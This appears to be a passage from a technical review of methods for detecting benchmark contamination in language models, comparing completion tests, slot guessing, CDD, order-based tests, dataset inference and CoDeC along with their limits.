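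Some of these passages followed a simple pattern, such as counting, so a model could continue them without having seen them. Others had near-copies in the training data or shared shorter runs of words with it. For an auditor, a near-copy of a test item is still a leak, so in those cases the completion test was right and the search for exact copies missed the leak.

The 40% figure probably doesn't carry over to typical test items. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with an Olmo model and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting one leaves plenty of others for the model to learn from.

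### Guessing a hidden answer option

*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced TS-Guessing, short for Testset Slot Guessing. The model sees a multiple-choice question with the correct answer marked and one wrong option hidden, and has to write the hidden option. Knowing the subject helps less than in an ordinary test, because a question can have many possible wrong answers.

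ChatGPT restored the exact wording of 52% of the hidden answer options in MMLU, and GPT-4 restored 57%. On five other benchmarks, neither model exceeded 12%. One MMLU question asked which of four options is not a non-state actor that threatens the United States. The answer was "China", and ChatGPT supplied the hidden option "Drug traffickers". When the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its success rate rose to nearly 100%. This shows that the test can detect a heavy leak, but the researchers did not try a light one.

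A model can sometimes predict a wrong option without having seen the question. If the ferry item offered 43, 32, 59 and 21, a model could get 32 by leaving out the people who got on. Deng and colleagues therefore removed questions with mathematical symbols, very simple options or options that resembled one another, so their test can't show whether a model has seen those questions.

A test that asks the model to repeat the wrong options will also miss any leak that left them out. A website might publish the question with only its answer and a worked solution. That is enough for a model to gain from the leak, but the model would have no way of knowing the other three options. The same is true of a leak that rewords the question and uses new options.

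A model can also pass by misunderstanding the task. Deng and colleagues found that most of the additional open models they tried wrote the correct answer instead of the hidden wrong one, regardless of the instructions. Llama 2 restored none of the MMLU options exactly, but it is hard to say how much of that was because it had not memorized them.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, on the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 restored far fewer options on newly generated questions than on three existing benchmarks. The gap could mean that the older benchmarks leaked, or that their wrong options are easier to guess.

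*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses a looser rule on 513 MMLU questions. It flags a question if the model gets at least half the words of a hidden option, or if it fills in the question's longest content word after the researchers blank it out. The study puts the chance of guessing that word at about 0.002%, but that assumes a random pick from the model's vocabulary, and context makes guessing much easier. In the ferry item the longest word is "passengers", and a model that saw "A ferry leaves the harbour with 48" followed by a blank could fill it in at once. If only the first occurrence were blank, the model could copy the word from the final sentence.

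### Measuring how alike a model's answers are

CDD, or contamination detection via output distribution, doesn't ask for the missing part of an item. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, based it on the idea that a model usually words its answer differently each time, but keeps returning to the same text if it has memorised one. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model the question and record its most likely output, s₀, by always choosing the most probable next token.
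2. Generate 50 more outputs, s₁ to s₅₀, with some randomness (a temperature of 0.8).
3. Count the edits that separate each of these from s₀. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.
4. Calculate the peakedness, which is the share of outputs that are close to s₀:

Peak = (1/n) Σ 1[ED(sᵢ, s₀) ≤ α · l]

Here n is the number of random outputs, ED is the number of edits, and l is the length of the longest output, capped at 100 tokens. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With the usual α of 0.05, an output is close if it differs from s₀ by at most 5 edits in 100 tokens.

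Suppose a model solves the ferry item in at most 60 tokens, which allows 3 edits, and 12 of its 50 outputs are within that limit. The peakedness is 12/50 = 0.24. CDD flags anything above 0.01 by default, so even one close output in 50 (0.02) triggers a flag.

CDD compares a model's outputs with the model's most likely output instead of the official solution. Dong and colleagues designed it this way to catch reworded leaks, where the model may have memorised a different solution. They fine-tuned four models with about 7 billion parameters on GSM8K or HumanEval, in original or reworded form, for up to 20 passes. CDD reached an AUROC of 76% on code and 85% on maths, while the other detectors reached at most 57% and 70%, and they report that only CDD remained effective on reworded leaks. CDD would probably miss a leak that contained only the questions, because the model would have no leaked answer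 to repeat.

CDD can flag a model that is confident in its answer but hasn't memorized it. Dong and colleagues argue that if each token has a probability of 95%, two outputs will share the same 100 tokens only about 0.5% of the time. But with 50 outputs, at least one would match s₀ exactly for about a quarter of such questions, and one match is enough for a flag. At a probability of 99%, more than a third of all outputs would match. A strong model may well assign probabilities that high when solving a simple problem like the ferry item.

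This makes CDD's result for ChatGPT hard to interpret. With a much stricter threshold, CDD flagged 41% of HumanEval, 11% of a version with translated and altered problems, and none of 90 recent CodeForces problems. A leak of HumanEval would produce this pattern. But ChatGPT also solved 72%, 47% and 8% of the three sets, respectively, so the flags may partly reflect its confidence in its solutions.

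### Leaks that a model can't recite

In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) tested CDD on models that had learned from leaked items without fully memorising them. He used three Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. For the GSM8K experiments, he fine-tuned them on 300 ordinary problems plus 1, 5 or 10 copies of each of 100 leaked ones, with their solutions. He then checked whether each detector could distinguish the leaked problems from 100 unseen ones.

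Some models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The table shows the detectors' accuracy for the largest model after three passes through the data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Weights trained, relative to model size | Copies | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (light LoRA) | 1 | 50% | 58% |
| | 5 | 50% | 63% |
| | 10 | 51% | 78% |
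| 6% (heavier LoRA) | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| | 5 | 59% | 100% |
| | 10 | 92% | 100% |
| 100% (full fine-tuning) | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| | 5 | 51% | 100% |
| | 10 | 96% | 100% |

With light fine-tuning, CDD was no better than guessing even when the model had trained on ten copies of each problem. Its accuracy rose above 90% only once the model's outputs had collapsed into near-copies of a single text. More training could also cause this collapse. In the same setup, training for 20 passes instead of three raised CDD's accuracy from 51% to 92%.

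Perplexity did at least as well as CDD in every comparison, including those on HumanEval and MATH. It detects a small rise in the probability of the leaked text, whereas CDD detects the rise only if it is large enough to make the outputs nearly identical. Sela chose the best threshold for each detector using the test items themselves, so values slightly above 50%, such as the 58%, could be due to chance.

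One of the leaked problems asks how many crayons Martha has after losing half of her 18 and buying 20 more. After full fine-tuning, the model reproduced the official solution and the answer, 29. After light fine-tuning on ten copies, its most likely output ended in 42 and a random output ended in 38. The lightly tuned model had seen the problem repeatedly but could neither recite the solution nor solve the problem. The experiment shows that CDD can miss a leak, but Sela did not report benchmark scores, so it does not show that the missed leak raised them.

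How far this applies to large models is uncertain. Sela warns against extrapolating and suggests that the result depends on the absolute number of weights trained. Light LoRA trains about 4 million weights in a model with 7 billion parameters, but fewer than 1 million in his largest model. This may be why CDD worked for Dong and colleagues. Larger models also tend to memorise more. However, with ten copies, leaked problems made up 1,000 of the 1,300 training examples, whereas an accidental leak in pretraining would be a tiny part of the data. This difference makes collapse less likely in pretraining and explains why perplexity did so much better here than in the pretraining experiments.

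Evidence from larger models suggests that a leak can raise scores even when the model can't recite the full item. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest exactly in 8.2% of cases but gave the correct answer in 18.4%. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, since the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B got 7.4% right. Subtracting that 7.4% would still leave 11% correct, more than the 8.2% completed exactly.

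Dong and colleagues designed a correction to remove the effect of memorisation. It discards repeated outputs and any output within two edits of the most likely one. After seven exposures to leaked programming problems, a model's score had risen from 21.9% to 55.3%. The correction reduced it to 36.4%, still well above the clean model's corrected score of 20.9%. Much of the gain therefore came from outputs that differed from the most likely one by more than two edits, though some may still have been looser copies of a memorised solution.

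Anand looked for misses of this kind in two models that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math models on responses from its much larger R1. The 7-billion-parameter version started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of their text. After distillation, it completed 2.6%, and only 1.6% of the problems were still flagged after the comparison with other model families.

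If the original model trained on those problems, the distilled model in effect did too, and the completion test missed it. Anand calls the result "consistent with, not proof of" a false negative. Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so the leak itself is inferred from the earlier completion test. Distillation may also have removed the benefit of the leak along with the ability to recite the problems, in which case the clean result would be misleading about the model's history, but the leak would not have inflated its score.

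He also used Olmo 3 to check whether the test flags problems that a model saw in training. Olmo 3's training data had no searchable index, so he took a run of 15 words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem and searched for it in a large web corpus and in the training data of Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2. The test flagged 1 of the 28 problems whose words appeared in the web corpus and 16 of the 163 whose words appeared in neither source. If those searches are a fair guide to what Olmo 3 saw, the test missed nearly all the leaked problems, and most of the problems it flagged had guessable endings.

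## What happens when the answers leak without the questions?

Most detectors start from a test item's question, so they can miss a leak that contains only the answer. They also flag items whose question leaked without the answer. Few experiments have tested the two kinds of leak separately, so it is less clear how much either one matters.

### Answer keys, worked solutions and source pages

An answer can appear in training data without its question in several ways:

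- An answer key lists answers by number, such as "Item 212: 43".
- A worked solution gives the steps without the problem, such as "A third of 48 is 16, so 32 stay aboard, and 11 more makes 43".
- A source page states the fact that the question asks for. An encyclopaedia article that calls Bamako the capital of Mali answers the question "What is the capital of Mali?"

A leaked answer key seldom helps much, because test prompts rarely include the item's number. A worked solution reveals the whole calculation, and a source page teaches the model something it is expected to know.

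Whether these texts count as contamination depends on the definition. Palavalli and colleagues define contamination as any leaked information that signals the correct answer to at least one test item. They count answers without inputs as contamination mainly when the task is to write text, since a leaked summary reveals a lot even without the book it summarises. A label such as 0 or 1 means nothing without its input, so they think leaking it may do no harm. By that reasoning, the worked solution to the ferry problem is a leak, a bare "B" is not, and "43" is a borderline case. Palavalli and colleagues treat knowledge from other sources as a normal part of training, but Angulo and colleagues would class the source material for a test item as derivative contamination.

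*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a tool for auditing multiple-choice benchmarks, searches the web for each question together with its correct answer. A language model then judges whether the exact or nearly exact item appears in the results. The tool explicitly excludes source pages that contain only the relevant knowledge, because they would not lead a model to memorise the exact item.

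Without a rule like this, almost every question about a documented fact would count as contaminated. But the stated reason concerns only exact memorisation, and a model can benefit from a text without memorising the item. The rule also means BenchMarker should ignore an answer key or solution page that leaves out the question.

### Questions that leak without their answers

*Infini-gram mini* breaks down what leaked along with each question. It splits each question into overlapping 50-character strings and flags the question if at least 80% of the strings occur in the corpus. A language model then sorts the flagged questions by what the matching documents contain.

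| What the matching document contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer phrased differently | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text that happens to match | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

One benchmark question asks which unit best expresses the distance between galaxies. A web page reproduced it with all four options but did not indicate the correct one. In the newest of the three corpora, almost a third of the flagged items were like this, so a high contamination rate doesn't necessarily mean the answers leaked.

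The table has no row for answers without questions because the researchers searched only for questions. They did this because an answer can be as short as a number or an option letter. For reading benchmarks, they searched for the passage instead and found 40.1% of a SQuAD sample in DCLM-baseline. Some of these matches may be ordinary copies of the Wikipedia articles that SQuAD uses.

Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, also distinguished questions that leaked alone from questions that leaked with their answers. They searched the web for each question and its correct answer, then checked whether Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had indexed the matching pages.

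| Benchmark | Questions checked | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13,987 | 678 | 3,399 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 46 | 1,201 |
| C-Eval | 1,346 | 69 | 547 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 0 | 14 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3 | 17 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 53 | 283 |

Of the 6,310 leaked questions, 849 (13%) appeared without their answers. The true share may be higher, because a search query that includes the answer favours pages that contain it.

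BenchMarker adapts this search but flagged almost none of the HellaSwag questions it sampled, while Li and colleagues flagged 12% of the benchmark. The rule about source pages probably explains much of the difference. In HellaSwag, a model has to choose how a text continues, and the benchmark draws on articles from the how-to site WikiHow. The original article contains both the text and its correct ending, though not as a multiple-choice question, so a model that trained on the article has seen something close to a verbatim leak.

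Researchers disagree about whether a question-only leak is contamination at all. Li and colleagues count it as a less serious form. So do Jiang and colleagues in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), where they trained one of their deliberately contaminated GPT-2 models on test texts without the answers. Palavalli and colleagues don't count it as contamination but as transductive learning (training on the test inputs without their labels), although they expect it to raise scores by making the model more familiar with the subject matter.

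The accuracy figures from Li and colleagues do not settle the matter. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters had these scores:

| Group of questions | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| No leak found | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| Question only | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Question and answer | 71.6% | 57.7% |

Seeing a question in advance is unlikely to make a model 12 points worse at answering it, so the MMLU questions that leaked without their answers were probably harder to begin with. The ARC gain amounts to only about two questions. All the accuracies that Li and colleagues report for ARC's question-only group are multiples of 1/24, so the group seems to contain just 24 questions. The model got 13 of them right, compared with the 11 that its score on the clean questions would predict.

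### Why leaked answers are hard to find

The searches used for Infini-gram mini, BenchMarker and the report by Li and colleagues all include the question. Olmo 3's filter scores answers, but only after it has matched the question. None of these methods can find an answer that leaked without its question, such as "Item 212: 43".

Searching for the answer alone doesn't work either. Millions of documents contain the number 43, and the letter B is even more common. With four-option multiple-choice questions, the answer key to an unrelated 200-question quiz would also match the benchmark's key on about 50 questions by chance.

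The order of the answers is much more distinctive. Twenty random letters from A to D have a 1 in 4²⁰ chance of matching a given sequence, or about one in a trillion. A developer could search for long stretches of the answer key, but this would fail if a website had shuffled the questions or published only a few of the answers. Olmo 3's filter cannot run this search because it scores each test item separately.

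Long answers are easier to search for. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues studied translation benchmarks, where each answer is a complete text. Before their experiment, they searched the training data separately for the original texts and the translations. They flagged a test item if the longest match covered more than 70% of either text, which happened for about 10% of the items. The same approach could find a copy of a benchmark's official solution to the ferry problem, but not a solution worded differently.

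Detectors that query the model have a similar problem, because the ferry question was not in the training data. A probability test measures the probability of the question's text, and a completion test has the model continue it. CDD, which measures how similar a model's answers are to each other, could in principle catch a memorised solution, but only if the question triggered it, and the model never saw the two together.

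### An experiment with four kinds of leak

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, tested whether a probability test can detect an answer-only leak. They used Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters, and items from SQuAD:

1. They chose 200 items to leak and held back another 200.
2. They continued the model's training for 400 steps on ordinary text from the Pile, mixed with four copies of each leaked item. Separate models received the exact question and answer, a paraphrase, the item with its words shuffled, or only the answer.
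3. They trained a clean model from the same starting point, with the same background text in the same order and for the same number of steps, but without the leaked items.
4. In each model, they compared the average loss on the leaked items with the loss on the held-back ones. They then subtracted the clean model's gap from the contaminated model's gap:

signal = (gap in the contaminated model) − (gap in the clean model).

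They expressed the signal relative to the clean model's scores and ran the whole comparison five times with different random seeds.

| What leaked | Average signal | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | 0.90 to 1.07 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.84 |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| Answer only | −0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |

In every run, the signal was clearly above zero for the first three forms and indistinguishable from zero for the answer-only leak.

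The clean models, which had not trained on any of the answers, showed a gap about as large as the 0.19 measured for the answer-only leak before the subtraction, possibly because the leaked items were a little easier to predict than the held-back ones. An auditor without a clean copy of the model could easily mistake such a gap for a leak. More repetition would probably not expose the mistake, since three earlier runs without the subtraction all gave similar values (0.12 to 0.18).

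The strong paraphrase signal is surprising because other experiments found that rewording hides most leaks from probability tests. One reason may be that these paraphrases kept the answer word for word. Each reworded question could also share with its original up to 60% of the distinct words in the two versions combined. The paraphrases therefore fall somewhere between the ferry item with three changed words and the bus version.

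The ranking of the four forms is less certain than it appears in the table, because the models trained on different amounts of leaked material. Only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed the quality checks, so the paraphrase model trained on fewer leaked items. Answers are also much shorter than full items, so the answer-only model trained on far less leaked text. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences between neighbouring rows was statistically significant.

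The experiment also does not prove that answer-only leaks leave no trace. The uncertainty in a single run was large enough to hide a signal of up to about 0.2. In one of the five runs with this form of leak, the test raised a false alarm 31% of the time when none of the audited items had leaked, although its nominal rate was 5%. Shihab and colleagues tried only probability-based scores, on one small model and one benchmark, and did not measure whether the leaked answers improved the model's SQuAD score.

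### How much do leaked answers raise scores?

There is little direct evidence on this question. Two experiments trained models on test answers alone and then measured their scores, but in both, the answers were longer texts, not single numbers or letters.

Kocyigit and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens mixed with items from a 2023 translation benchmark. One item pairs the German sentence "Diego Cocca wird neuer Nationaltrainer von Mexiko" with an English translation. Some models were trained on both together in the format of the test, some on only the original, and some on only the translation. The items appeared 1, 10 or 100 times.

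The researchers measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. When the original sentences and their translations leaked together, the larger model gained up to 30 points. When only the translations leaked, scores rose for some language pairs but not for others, and additional copies made little difference. The changes were about the same on a 2024 benchmark that had not leaked, so the leaked translations gave the models almost no special advantage on the matching test items. Leaking only the original sentences had similarly little effect.

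Two partial leaks can raise scores more than one, however. In another set of runs, the models saw the original and the translation as separate texts, with nothing linking them. This raised scores more than leaking the translation alone, though less than leaking the pair in the test format. The extra gain was greater in the larger model and when the two texts appeared in the same training batch. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that solution fragments and discussions can remain after a developer removes the original questions, and that several partial clues may together point to the answer. For the ferry item, a numbered list of questions on one site and a numbered answer key on another might do more harm together than either would alone.

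Kocyigit and colleagues could do only one run per condition, and scores for individual language pairs fluctuated during training. They therefore based their conclusions on averages, which could hide a small score increase caused by leaked answers.

Palavalli and colleagues repeated their GPT-2 experiment on three summarisation benchmarks. When the extra pretraining contained the test summaries without the documents, the model scored lower on all three than with no extra pretraining. But even leaking the documents and summaries together mostly helped no more than training on other documents of the same kind, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a small benefit from the summaries alone.

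A translation or summary shares much with its source, which should help a model connect the two. Since leaked translations and summaries had little effect by themselves, a bare answer such as "43" seems even less likely to help. Worked solutions to maths problems are different because a model can learn a method from them, but neither experiment included any.

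## Can a test on a whole benchmark find a leak of only part of it?

A whole-benchmark test can find a partial leak if enough of the items leaked and each left a strong enough trace. Researchers developed such tests because most probability scores do little better than guessing at whether a single item leaked, but a tiny advantage on each of hundreds of items can add up to strong evidence.

Suppose a detector's scores average 0 on clean items and 0.2 on seen ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC is about 56%, so a verdict on the ferry item alone would be little better than a guess. An average over 500 items varies much less, with a standard error of 1/√500, or about 0.045. If all 500 items leaked, the average would be about 0.2, or 4.5 standard errors above that of a clean benchmark. If only 50 leaked, it would be about 0.02, less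 than half a standard error, and the auditor would probably miss the leak.

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, observed this effect with real leaks. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included one copy of each of four benchmarks. Five probability scores had AUROCs of about 50% on single items. A pooled test on the same model gave p-values (the probability of a result at least this strong if nothing had leaked) between 0.0007 and 0.000007.

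Their test requires a benchmark's makers to create several rewordings of each item before release and publish only one. A different secret key steers the choice of words in each rewording. Later, the makers check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published wording than to the private ones. Comparing versions of the same item removes most of the variation in difficulty between items. Without this pairing, only one of the four benchmarks had a p-value below 0.05. Auditors need a different design for benchmarks that are already public and have no private versions.

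### Does the model favour the published order?

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the items in a benchmark's file. Suppose a problem about a baker comes right after the ferry item. A model that trained on the whole file may have learned this sequence, and would then assign a higher probability to the baker problem after the ferry item than after any other. A model that never saw the file has no reason to favour that order. The test has five steps:

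1. Cut the file into blocks of neighbouring items, called shards. A file of 1,000 items might give 50 shards of 20 items each.
2. Compute the log-probability of each shard in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the shard about 50 times and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the log-probability of the published order.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference across all shards is further above zero than chance would explain.

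This design gives the test a guarantee against false alarms that ordinary probability tests lack. If the items could just as easily have appeared in any order, a model that was not trained on the file will assign a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones only by chance. At a threshold of 0.05, the test therefore flags about 5% of clean benchmarks, however easy their text is to predict. The guarantee is approximate because it relies on averages over many shards and shuffles.

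The test fails if the order of the items carries information, for instance because they are numbered or near-duplicates are next to each other. Oren and colleagues suspect this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 test files, which the test flagged even for models that could not have seen them. Benchmark makers can prevent the problem by shuffling the items before publication.

To measure the test's power, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. Three test sets appeared once in the training data, and the test missed them all, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. Three others appeared ten times, and their p-values were 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In another experiment, with one to seven copies, the test found some test sets at two copies, and the researchers put the detection threshold at around four. The test also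 found PIQA at 50 copies, a leak that Braun's probes of the model's activations had missed, with a p-value too small for the computer to represent.

Oren and colleagues argue that missing a single copy may do little harm, because Magar and Schwartz found that one copy barely affected scores. But that evidence comes from a much smaller model.

The test misses leaks that don't preserve the order of the items. If a hundred quiz sites each copied the ferry item on its own, training would raise its probability by about the same amount whatever came before it, so the increase would cancel out in step 4. A model could memorise every item and its answer from such isolated copies and still pass. The test also misses shuffled copies, and developers often shuffle fine-tuning data themselves. A reworded copy would mostly teach the model the order of the reworded items rather than the original ones. Rastogi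 and colleagues add that the test requires the model to have processed large parts of the file together in a single context window during training.

The test is more likely to detect a leak if the leaked part is an unbroken section of the file. If the first quarter leaked, the model would assign a higher probability to the published order in about a quarter of the shards, which might be enough to detect the leak if the training data contained many copies. The experiments included only complete, verbatim test sets, so they don't show how large a leaked section must be for the test to detect it.

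Oren and colleagues also tested five public models on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. If their 38 published p-values were independent, at least one would be that low by chance about 4% of the time. They conclude that the models probably did not see most of these test sets more than 2 to 10 times. This conclusion covers only copies in the published order.

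### Comparing the benchmark with unseen items

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, pool many probability scores instead of looking at the order. Their method, dataset inference, works in four steps:

1. Collect unseen items of the same kind as the suspected ones, and split both groups in half.
2. Compute 52 scores for each item, including variants of perplexity, Min-K% and comparisons with altered neighbours.
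3. On the first half of each group, fit a linear formula that weights the scores so as to separate suspected items from unseen ones.
4. Apply the formula to the other halves and use a t-test to check whether the suspected items look more like training data.

The weights are necessary because no single score worked on all the texts tested. Some scores did well on one part of the Pile and worse than guessing on another. Testing on a separate half prevents a chance pattern in the first half from counting as evidence.

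With 1,000 texts from each of 20 parts of the Pile, the method detected all 20 in a model with 12 billion parameters, at a threshold of 0.1. It raised no false alarms when Maini and colleagues compared two groups of unseen texts. About 100 texts were enough to detect more than half of the parts. The model had seen every suspected text, so these results don't show how well the method finds a partial leak. Rastogi and colleagues applied the method to their four benchmarks, each leaked once in full, and it detected two.

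The comparison items are the weak point. They must be private, so that they can't have leaked too, and they must not differ systematically from the suspected items. An author might have unpublished drafts of a book to use, and a benchmark's makers could hold back a random share of the items. If no such items were kept, *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that the source of the original items may no longer be available. Someone could write new problems about ferries and buses, but if they were slightly harder or worded differently, step 3 might learn to tell old problems from new ones.

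### Do examples from the benchmark still help?

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, short for contamination detection via context, which needs no comparison set. It relies on the observation that a model usually predicts a text better after seeing a similar one. If the ferry item comes from a benchmark the model hasn't trained on, putting another problem from that benchmark before it shows the model the style and format, so the model assigns the ferry text a higher probability. The added problem helps little if the model has already trained on the benchmark, and it may disturb what the model has memorised.

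For each item x, the method computes

Δ(x) = (average log-probability of x's tokens after another item) − (average log-probability of x's tokens alone).

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If an example lowers the probability of 170 of 200 items, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign, scores below 60% as no evidence of contamination, and anything between as ambiguous.

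CoDeC separated datasets that models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 76% to 90% for three probability scores. But the unseen datasets included newer benchmarks, a system log and a meeting transcript, which also differ from the training data in many other ways. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence because they compare the same dataset before and after training, and scores rose above 90% each time.

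A high CoDeC score does not show which items leaked, or even whether any did. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, the score was also high on MMLU questions the model had not seen. This could help CoDeC detect a partial leak, since a few leaked items might raise the score for the whole benchmark. But legitimate training on a benchmark's training set could have the same effect.

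CoDeC also gave high scores when a model had been trained on reworded items. Unseen items of the same kind can score high too, so this doesn't prove that CoDeC detected training on those particular problems. But it might still flag the bus version, which a test for exact wording would miss.

Large models can score below CoDeC's threshold even on data they were trained on. Alibaba included the GSM8K training set in the training data of its Qwen2.5 models and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. CoDeC gave an instruction-tuned version with 1.5 billion parameters a score of 100% on the training set and 27% on the test set, correctly distinguishing the two. It gave the version with 72 billion parameters 45% on the training set, which its rule would treat as no evidence of contamination. Zawalski and colleagues think larger models depend less on memorised patterns.

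The format can also cause misses and false alarms. Adding labels such as "Question:" lowers the score even for training data, because the model then learns the labels from the example. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. The researchers attribute this to heavy tuning for chat that makes the model poor at continuing ordinary text.

CoDeC's percentage should not be read as the share of items that leaked. *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* (2025) proposes a score meant to increase with that share, but the score varied by about 18% on average between repeated runs.

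### How often the verdicts are right

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested dataset inference and CoDeC on 25 models. They also included post-hoc dataset inference, a variant for auditors who have no unseen items. This method trains a small language model on part of the suspected data and uses it to generate artificial endings for the remaining texts. Two classifiers are then trained to distinguish real endings from artificial ones, one using only the text and the other also using probability scores from the model under test. If the second classifier does better, that counts as evidence of a leak.

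Of 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct. The table adds up their results by method, with CoDeC's ambiguous scores counted as incorrect.

| Models and data | Dataset inference | Post-hoc variant | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia models, four parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 models, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, two benchmarks | 18 of 28 | not run | 11 of 28 |
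| Polish models, three fine-tuning datasets | 47 of 66 | not run | 35 of 66 |
| All | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

The OLMo 2 row shows why a count of correct verdicts can mislead. The only leak in that row was of the GSM8K training set, into three models, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been right in 15 of 18 cases. The post-hoc variant was right in 13, but it caught only one of the three leaks.

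Dataset inference did well on the Pile, where the comparison texts were of the same kind. On OLMo 2 it detected all three GSM8K leaks but also raised six false alarms, on the MMLU and DROP training sets, which the developers had not used. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the training and test sets of these benchmarks differ in difficulty or style. The method also missed data that models had been trained on, including the training set of the medical benchmark MedQA in all seven medical models.

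The post-hoc variant failed for lack of data. With 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, the small model wrote endings so unlike the real ones that the text-only classifier told them apart with AUROCs of 79% to 90%. This left little for the probability scores to add. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a model trained on nearly all the data, those AUROCs fell to between 51% and 57%, and correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Few benchmarks have that much text.

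CoDeC did no better than chance at telling training sets from test sets. It flagged every part of the Pile, whether or not the model had seen it, and so was right half the time. Of the three OLMo 2 models, it flagged the GSM8K training set in one and the GSM8K test set, which none of them had trained on, in two. These errors matter less to someone who only wants to know whether a model is familiar with a kind of problem than to someone who wants to know whether the test items leaked.

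### The smallest leak a test can detect

Some of these misses might disappear with a better score or a larger benchmark. Shihab and colleagues calculated how far such improvements can go. Their analysis uses three quantities:

- α is the leaked fraction, the share of the benchmark's items that the model has seen.
- m is the number of items the auditor tests.
- ρ is the separability, a measure of how differently the model behaves on seen and clean items.

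If P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of an outcome for a clean and a seen item, then

ρ² = average over clean items of (P₁/P₀ − 1)².

Suppose a detector labels 10% of clean items and 20% of seen items as suspicious. The ratio P₁/P₀ is 2 for a suspicious item and 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for any other item. This gives ρ² = 0.1 × 1² + 0.9 × 0.11² = 0.11, so ρ is about 0.33. If the detector labeled seen and clean items as suspicious at the same rate, ρ would be 0 and adding more items would not help find the leak.

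For a detector that averages its scores, the auditor needs the separation e:

e = (average score of seen items − average score of clean items) / standard deviation for clean items.

In the example, e = (0.2 − 0.1)/0.3 = 0.33, the same as ρ. In general, e can be smaller than ρ but never larger, because a score may lose some of the available information.

If only a fraction α of the items leaked, the benchmark's average score shifts by α × e standard deviations. The standard error of that average is 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift is α × e × √m standard errors, or at most α × ρ × √m. If the leaked fraction is half as large, detecting the leak takes four times as many items.

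Shihab and colleagues proved that a cleverer way of combining the results can't escape this limit. For any test on independently chosen items,

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − ½ √((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1).

If 20 of the ferry benchmark's 200 items leak and the auditor has only the labels from the example, then α = 0.1 and the right-hand side is about 0.75. A test with a 5% false alarm rate must therefore miss the leak at least 70% of the time.

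The proof assumes that training on leaked items does not change how the model behaves on the rest. This is doubtful for some benchmarks. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, training on half the MuSR mysteries raised scores on the other half just as much.

To plan an audit, one can turn the relationship around and calculate the smallest leaked fraction that a test should detect:

α_min = 2.486 / (e × √m).

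The number 2.486 is the sum of 1.645, for a false alarm rate of 5%, and 0.841, for a power of 80%. The table applies the formula to benchmarks of different sizes. The AUROCs assume that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Separation e | AUROC on single items | 30 items | 200 items | 500 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 45% | 18% | 11% | 4% |
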